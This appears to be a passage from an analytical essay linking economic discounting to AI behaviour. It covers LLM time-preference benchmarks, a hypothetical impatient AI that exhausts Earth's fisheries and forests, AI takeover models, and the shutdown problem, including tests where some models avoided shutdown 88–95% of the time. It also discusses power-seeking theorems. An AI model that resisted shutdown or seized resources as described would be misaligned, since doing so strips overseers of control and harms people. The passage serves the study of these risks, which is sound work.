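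Rivalry alone is a less likely explanation for depletion in the second benchmark than in GovSim, since self-interested users who calculated correctly would have preserved the reserve. But the models might have depleted it because they failed to work out how it would regrow, not because they were impatient. Inattention similarly made people look impatient in van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans's experiment. If the models still drained the reserve when given a forecast of it before each decision, impatience would be a more plausible explanation.

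### Choices between money now and money later

Researchers can also ask models directly to choose between money now and money later, without a stock to harvest or any rivals. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) had 16 models choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and then found the yearly interest rate between 0% and 20% that best fitted each model's choices.

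The reliability score measures how well that rate fits the model's choices. A model scores 1 if it always waits when the later sum is above the cutoff and never waits when the sum is below it.

| Model | Implied yearly interest rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 |
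| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |

Newer models tended to be more consistent. Fish and colleagues tested six models by giving the user one of 36 different names, which made almost no difference. When they told 15 models to apply a particular interest rate, the models chose correctly at least 94% of the time.

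Most of these rates look like ordinary returns on savings or investments, so they may reflect the models' estimates of the user's opportunity cost of capital rather than impatience.

These implied discount rates would be high enough to endanger a slow-growing species. If each model managed the imaginary whales, which have an r of 5%, at its implied rate and with no catching costs, GPT-5 mini would keep 24,000 of them, GPT-5 would keep about 2,000, and 11 of the 16 models would kill them all. But all of these rates are far too low to make emptying the GovSim lake worthwhile.

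Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a 27-question survey that psychologists use with people. It assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum A that arrives in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now. A higher k means less patience. The models had k values of 0.0016 to 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people. At those values, $100 in a month is worth $93–$95 now for a model and $72 for a person.

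The models look patient only when compared with people. With a k of 0.0016, $100 in a year is worth $63 today, which implies a yearly interest rate of 58%, far above any rate in *EconEvals*.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried a second method on two small Qwen3 models. They varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's choice switched.

| Who answered | k from the survey | Mean k from the flip, direct answers | Mean k from the flip, with written reasoning |
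|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.076 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude | 0.0016 | not tested | not tested |
| People | 0.013 | not tested | not tested |

By this method the same two models seem much less patient than people, although the human figure comes only from the survey. These averages leave out the questions on which a model never switched. When made to write out its reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and it gave inflation as a reason for not waiting even when the later sum was only $85. In another case it switched between $924 and $925, although it gave nearly the same argument for taking the money now both times.

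Small models may simply be bad at such questions. In a separate test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. They set a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. A later version of Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was presented first. The best models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

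How a model's discount rate changes with delay matters, as well as how high the rate is. Fish and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mazeika and colleagues suggesting that language models may discount hyperbolically. An agent that did so could endanger a stock if it kept replanning, as in Duncan and colleagues' fishery.

### Do stated choices predict harvests?

None of these studies measured a model's choices about money and then gave the same model sole control of a slow-growing stock. A model's choices in the two settings might not match. It may apply a market interest rate when it advises someone about $100 but not when it decides how many fish to catch. It may also spare fish because much writing about fishing favours conservation, or deplete them because it misjudges their growth.

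An experiment like the one missing from the research on people would settle this. A model would manage a logistic stock for a user, with no rivals, no catching costs, a fixed price and no announced end. It would have a tool that calculates regrowth, as some of Hey and colleagues' participants did, and the instructions would not mention animals. In separate conversations, the same model would choose between earlier and later sums of money for the same user.

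The stock's growth rate has to be close to the discount rates under test. In GovSim, where fish double every month, even large differences in patience would barely change how much the agents keep. With a growth rate of 12%, Clark's formula predicts that GPT-5 mini would keep the stock at 34% of carrying capacity and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at only 2.5%, given the discount rates implied by their choices about money. If both kept about the same amount, those choices would be a poor guide to how the models manage a stock.

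Some runs should also give the model the interest rate the user can earn, sometimes below r and sometimes above it. If a model exterminates the stock only when the rate is above r, it can apply Clark's rule. If it exterminates the stock in both cases or in neither, something other than the interest rate determines its harvest.

Researchers can also change a model's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this in the later version of Qwen3-4B by adding a signal to its internal calculations while it answered. At the most effective setting, the odds that it favoured the long-term option rose by a factor of about 3.4. Doing the same to a model that manages a fishery would show whether the preference that affects its answers also affects how much it catches.

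## What an impatient AI in control of Earth's resources would do

Clark's whale owner exterminates her herd because money grows faster than whales do. An AI that controlled every fishery, forest and mine on Earth, and discounted the future heavily, might treat all of them the same way. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The AI controls the stocks, and nobody can stop it or buy them from it.
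2. It discounts later benefits at a higher rate than the stocks grow.
3. It can turn the stocks into something it values, at a cost below what it gains.
4. It gives their survival little or no weight for its own sake.

If all four are true, the AI does best to use up the living stocks. It will usually also extract exhaustible resources faster than a patient owner would.

This is an extrapolation from Clark and Hotelling, who wrote about owners in a market, where somebody else buys the fish or the oil. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closer to the case. They model an AI that takes over all important decisions and maximizes the discounted total

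∫ e^(−ρt)·u(z_t) dt

where z is a good that people don't live on, such as paperclips. The AI diverts energy and materials to making it, and people die. In another version, the AI values some of the things people need but not others, so it cuts fresh water or oxygen to the minimum. Both outcomes follow at any rate of pure time preference, ρ, because the AI attaches no value to what it cuts. The model also has no stock that regrows, so there is no growth rate to compare with the AI's discount rate.

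### How an impatient AI could gain control

The first two premises are hard to reconcile. Taking control of the world's resources would probably require years of effort before it brought any benefit. An AI with a discount rate (δ) of 50% a year gives a benefit ten years away less than 1% of the weight it would give the same benefit today, so it would usually prefer a smaller immediate one.

An impatient AI could still end up in control if people handed control to it. Growiec and Prettner expect companies and governments to delegate more and more decisions to AI to cut costs and keep up with rivals. They also expect one system to dominate in the end, because software is easy to copy and small advantages compound. This kind of delegation doesn't require the AI to be patient.

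Such an AI's discount rate is hard to predict, because the rates that researchers infer from today's models vary widely with the method. An AI that controlled everything would have no outside lender, and so no market interest rate, so its discount rate would depend on ρ and on what its own investments could earn.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, see no reason to expect an AI to have a constant discount rate, which economists adopted mainly because it is easy to work with. Suppose an AI gives a benefit t years away the weight 1/(1 + t). Its discount rate is 100% at first and drops below 5% after 19 years. If it counts t from the date of each new plan, it never becomes patient. But it has a reason to rewrite its goals so that t is counted from a fixed date, because its later selves would otherwise abandon its plans. It could then preserve a stock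 as Strulik's planner does, provided each extra unit is worth more when the harvest is small.

The AI's developers might have prevented it from changing its goals, as a safety measure. If the AI discounts in this way, the safeguard would also prevent the change in goals that could save the stock.

### What an AI could do with the fish

The whale owner in Clark's model sells her whales to other people and invests the money. An AI that runs the whole economy has nobody outside it to sell to, so it can gain capital from dead whales only indirectly. For example, if people eat whale meat instead of beef, the land and fuel that would have produced the beef can be used to build power stations.

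This works for a few whales but not for 200,000 in one year, because people can eat only so much meat. Clark's assumption that every animal sells for the same price therefore fits the owner of one small stock better than someone who controls every stock. An AI that gains less from each additional animal it harvests may keep a stock that is already large, as in Cropper's model.

The cost of catching scarce animals protects them less from an AI than from a human fleet. With a δ of 20%, the owner of the imaginary whales keeps about 25,400 of them, because catching more would be too expensive. If robots make hunting ten times cheaper and the price of a whale stays the same, she keeps about 2,700.

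An AI might also want the land under a forest more than the timber. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) simulates a world in which AI's energy demand grows by 15% a year and solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. The model doesn't use discounting. If a hectare of panels yields more of what the AI values each year than a hectare of forest, even a perfectly patient AI will clear the forest, however fast the trees grow.

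### Profit and human welfare

The fourth premise depends on the AI's objective. An AI that maximizes profit takes people's need for fish into account only through what they will pay. If fish become scarce, their price rises, which gives the AI some reason to conserve them, but hungry people without money don't affect the price.

An AI that maximizes discounted human welfare has a reason to preserve whatever people need to stay alive. Suppose it can run down the world's soils, forests and fisheries in a way that makes everybody 10% better off for 50 years, after which humanity dies out. Otherwise, welfare stays at its present level forever. The AI chooses the shorter future if

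1.1·(1 − e^(−50ρ)) > 1

which is true when ρ is above 4.8%. If the end would come after 20 years instead, ρ has to be above 12%. The growth rate of the forests doesn't appear in the formula, because the AI cares about them only for what they do for people. As in Koopmans's doomsday model, enough impatience shortens human survival even when the planner counts every lost year as a loss.

Growiec and Prettner calculate a similar trade-off for a planner who cares about human welfare. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. A takeover makes it grow much faster, but humanity then dies out on a known date. The table shows how late that date must be for the planner to accept a takeover that raises growth to 20% a year.

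| Pure time preference (ρ) | Years until extinction, η = 1 | Years until extinction, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 331 | 6,568 |
| 1% | 104 | 1,191 |
| 3% | 50 | 382 |
| 5% | 36 | 227 |

Patience can make this planner less cautious. If the takeover would either kill everybody at once or bring 20% growth forever, a planner with an η of 1 accepts an 82% chance of extinction when ρ is 0.2%, but only 25% when ρ is 5%. The patient planner gives more weight to the centuries of growth that follow if the gamble succeeds. With an η of 2, extra wealth soon adds almost nothing to welfare, and neither planner would accept even a 1-in-80,000 chance of extinction.

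An AI that cared about people could still destroy something they needed by mistake. Perrings and Kinzig report that conservation biologists blame much of the undervaluing of wild species on ignorance of what those species do, such as helping soil hold water and nutrients. Some populations also survive only because animals keep arriving from elsewhere, so they will die out if the newcomers' original habitat is cleared, even if their own is protected. More patience would not correct such an error, though better ecological knowledge might.

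### Why a patient AI might also kill the whales

The second premise is about the whole discount rate, of which impatience is only one part. An AI that serves human welfare also discounts future goods because people will be richer later, as the Ramsey equation, δ = ρ + ηg, shows. Growiec and Prettner think that growth after an AI takeover could reach 20–30% a year, roughly the pace at which computing power has grown. If g is 20% and η is 1, δ is 20% even with no impatience (ρ = 0).

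At a growth rate of 1.75%, a perfectly patient AI with an η of 1 would keep 65,000 of the imaginary whales, assuming they cost nothing to catch and their price never changes. At any growth rate of 5% or more, it would keep none. When consumption grows by 20% a year, people are about 22,000 times richer after 50 years, so the AI places little value on saving whale meat for them. At that growth rate, reducing ρ from 2% to zero would lower δ only from 22% to 20%, and the AI would still keep no whales.

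The AI discounts goods at this rate, but it discounts welfare only at ρ. So in the example of the soils, forests and fisheries, fast growth gives a patient AI no reason to accept human extinction. It might sell off the whales and still protect whatever keeps people alive.

Growth has a different effect on exhaustible resources if demand for them grows too. In the first worked example for Hotelling's rule, buyers spent the same amount each year and owners extracted a share δ of the remaining stock. If spending on the resource grows at the rate g, owners extract a share δ − g, which equals ρ when η is 1. With that η, an AI with a ρ of 2% would extract 2% of the remaining stock each year whether the economy grew by 2% or by 20%, because growth raises later demand as much as it raises the discount rate.

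Better technology can also affect extraction through the interest rate. Long and Staehler (2014), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Green Technological Progress*, model a two-period world that gets its energy from fossil fuel and a renewable source. If renewable energy becomes cheaper and the interest rate stays the same, producers extract less fossil fuel in both periods. But people also become richer, and output may rise more in the second period than in the first. If people strongly prefer to consume early, the interest rate has to rise for them to accept the larger increase coming later.

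A higher interest rate speeds up extraction in the first period. It can also increase total extraction by bringing up fuel that would otherwise stay in the ground. Extracting fuel early makes the rest more expensive to reach, and producers care less about that later cost when the interest rate is high.

Long and Staehler's formulas show how large the effect could be. Suppose each period lasts 20 years and early extraction raises later costs half as strongly as the model allows. If the interest rate rises from 2% to 20% a year, first-period extraction rises by 25% and total extraction by 7%. If energy also becomes 10% cheaper relative to the cost of extraction, first-period extraction is still 12% higher, but the total is 4% lower. In the full model, the interest rate depends on people's preferences, and Long and Staehler find that better technology can either raise or lower it.

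An AI that made other investments more profitable could therefore speed up extraction without being impatient. But a high interest rate also makes new mines and wells more expensive, which, as Farzin argued, can slow extraction.

### When scarce animals gain value

The claim that a patient AI would kill the whales assumes that their price stays the same while everything else grows by 20% a year. Perrings and Kinzig add the growth rate of the price to that of the stock. With a δ of 20% and an intrinsic growth rate, r, of 5%, the AI keeps some whales if it expects their price to rise by more than 15% a year.

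How fast the price rises depends on how easily people can replace whales with other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When whale products become 1% more expensive relative to other goods, people reduce their use of them relative to other goods by σ%. If the catch stays constant while other consumption grows at the rate g, the price of a whale rises at g/σ. As long as whales are a small part of consumption, a patient AI with an η of 1 keeps the stock at which

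F′(x) + g/σ = g

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Yearly price rise if the catch is constant | Whales kept when g is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100,000 |
| 1.1 | 18.2% | 63,600 |
| 1.2 | 16.7% | 33,300 |
| 1.33 or more | 15% or less | 0 in the long run |

A small difference in σ therefore determines whether the species survives. When σ is above 1.33, the price eventually rises by 15% a year, but only because the catch dwindles along with the whales. Whale oil probably has a high σ, since other oils can replace it. σ is low for something that people need and machines cannot make.

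People may also value a living whale more as they get richer. Suppose they would pay $100 a year for each whale's existence, ρ is 1% and g is 20%, so δ is 21%. If that amount never changes, the future payments are worth $476 today, far less than the $10,000 a dead whale brings. If it grows with consumption, they are worth $10,000, the same as the dead whale. A welfare-maximizing AI would count this value, but a profit-maximizing one would count it only if it could charge for it.

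Growth of 20% a year also cannot last forever on one planet. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if total energy demand grew by 15% a year from today's level, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Their formula gives 50 years for 20% growth. One of them works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that could profit if industry moved into space, but the calculation is simple to check. Consumption could keep growing for longer if each unit of it needed less and less energy. Any planner who wanted to keep whales alive would have to stop the warming much sooner.

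Suppose consumption grows by 20% a year for 50 years and then stays level. After that, δ equals ρ, and a healthy herd can supply 2,500 whales a year forever. If ρ is zero, the total value of those later catches has no limit, so the AI should keep at least a breeding herd through the 50 years of growth. If ρ is 0.01%, the later catches are worth at most about 1,100 whales today, and if ρ is 1%, about 7. Pure time preference (ρ) makes almost no difference to δ while growth is fast, but it can determine whether any whales are left when growth ends.

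### Patience and the off switch

A patient AI may manage forests better but be harder to shut down. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some apparently modest conditions will often try to stop people from pressing their shutdown button, or to get it pressed, even if they have to give up something they value to do so. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up.

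A patient agent has more reason to avoid being shut down than an impatient one. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step for as long as it runs, and nothing after people shut it down. The rewards it would lose by being shut down after the current step are worth γ/(1 − γ) to it now, where γ is its discount factor. That is 9 units if γ is 0.9 and 99 if γ is 0.99. To reduce the chance of a shutdown from 50% to 10%, the agent would give up as much as 3.6 units of current reward in the first case and 39.6 in the second.

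If developers make an AI less patient so that people can switch it off more easily, the AI might therefore empty a fishery more quickly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that patience is among the properties that make an agent useful.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether Thornley's first theorem, about when agents interfere with the shutdown button, shows that a dangerous AI would be hard to stop. The theorem assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad objects that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about defying a request to shut down. Even an agent that didn't mind tampering might take the request as a sign that carrying on would cause a disaster. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

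This objection is convincing for an AI that cares about people's wishes, but it doesn't help with one that values only profit or paperclips, because that AI would see a request to stop only as an obstacle.

Thorstad also reviews tests by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown 88–95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers followed up with clearer instructions, which eliminated the resistance in all three models they tested. The wording of a request can evidently matter a lot, but these experiments did not vary the models' patience.

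Some researchers are trying to make AI agents patient without making them want to keep running. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, without preferring a longer run to a shorter one. Thorstad objects that such agents give up large gains when a longer run would let them do more good. In a fishery, such an agent would also need a reward for the fish it left behind, because for any fixed length of run, the largest total catch comes from catching all the remaining fish in the last step.

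### Do far-sighted agents accumulate resources?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. If this is right, patience makes the first premise more likely, because a patient AI has more reason to seek control of Earth's resources.

The proof covers an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward that depends on its state. The method for finding out what agents tend to do is to take a set of rewards, shuffle which state gets which, and count how often each action is best.

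In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave, and the other to a hall with nine rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. An agent with a γ of zero compares only the shutdown state with the hall, so each door is best in half of the shufflings of the rewards. An agent with a γ of 1 cares only about where it ends up, and shutdown is the best of the ten final states in one shuffling out of ten. Turner and colleagues also prove that keeping options open tends to be best at every γ, though only in environments with special symmetries, so impatience doesn't rule out the tendency.

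The same reasoning can favour conservation. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Exterminating a species is also irreversible, so a far-sighted AI might keep some whales in case they proved useful, even while it took land and energy away from people.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Turner and colleagues offer little argument that an agent that keeps its options open would also gather resources at others' expense. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options because it would have fewer others to interact with. Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a trained agent by counting shuffled rewards. A decent person isn't likely to harm an old lady at a road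 crossing just because there are more ways to harm her than to help her.

His other objection is that the results depend on how the designers describe shutdown. If they replace the single shutdown state with a large set of harmless ones, such as counting different numbers of sheep, the same reasoning about the number of states implies that most agents will enter that set and stay in it. A clever agent would presumably see that all these states amount to the same thing, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

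Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one choice offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so which one an agent is likely to take depends on its goals. An agent that is happy with nearly any outcome mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones.

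Tarsney concludes that the tendency is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, since such power would serve nearly any goal. An AI close to controlling all of Earth's resources would be in that position, unlike one competing with many equally powerful AIs and governments. Neither Thorstad nor Tarsney rules out the conjecture, but it has weaker support than Thornley's result on patience, which is a theorem.

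### When owners differ in patience

If several AIs, companies and governments control the stocks, the outcome depends on how they share ownership. *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) models a growing economy whose members discount future welfare by different yearly factors. They can own and trade parts of an exhaustible resource that costs nothing to extract. In the long run, the most patient members own all of the resource and capital, and their discount factor determines how fast the economy extracts the resource. If that factor is 0.99, the economy eventually extracts 1% of what is left each year.

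When the resource is public property and people vote on extraction, the voter with the median discount factor decides. If three voters have factors of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, the median is 0.95 and they extract 5% a year. Private ownership conserves more in this case but produces more inequality. Borissov and Pakhnin show that private ownership can conserve less than public ownership if inequality makes people more impatient or causes unrest, and that a well-chosen tax on capital income can prevent this.

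In such a market, an impatient AI would sell its resources to more patient owners, while a patient AI could legally acquire everything. Suppose an AI and a group of people start with equal wealth, with yearly discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97 respectively. Ignoring wages, the people would own 36% as much as the AI after a century, because they would spend a slightly larger share of their wealth every year.

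Borissov and Pakhnin leave out stocks that everyone can draw on. Tannira and Bettencourt's harvesting model, in which the stock grows by a fixed percentage and the reward is the logarithm of the catch, is easy to solve for two users who each take the other's policy as given. If their discount rates per year are d₁ and d₂, the share of the stock they leave each year is

1/(1 + d₁ + d₂)

Users who share a stock deplete it as fast as a sole owner whose discount rate is the sum of theirs. An AI that discounts at 10% takes 9.1% of the stock each year if it is the only user. If it shares the stock with people who discount at 1%, together they take 9.9% a year, so adding a patient user makes depletion slightly faster.

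Dividing the stock gives better results than sharing it. If the stock grows by 3% a year before harvesting, a shared stock shrinks by about 7% a year. If each side has its own half, the people's half grows by 2% a year while the AI's half shrinks by 6%. A forest can be divided this way if the AI respects the boundary, but a fish stock can't if the fish swim between the two halves.
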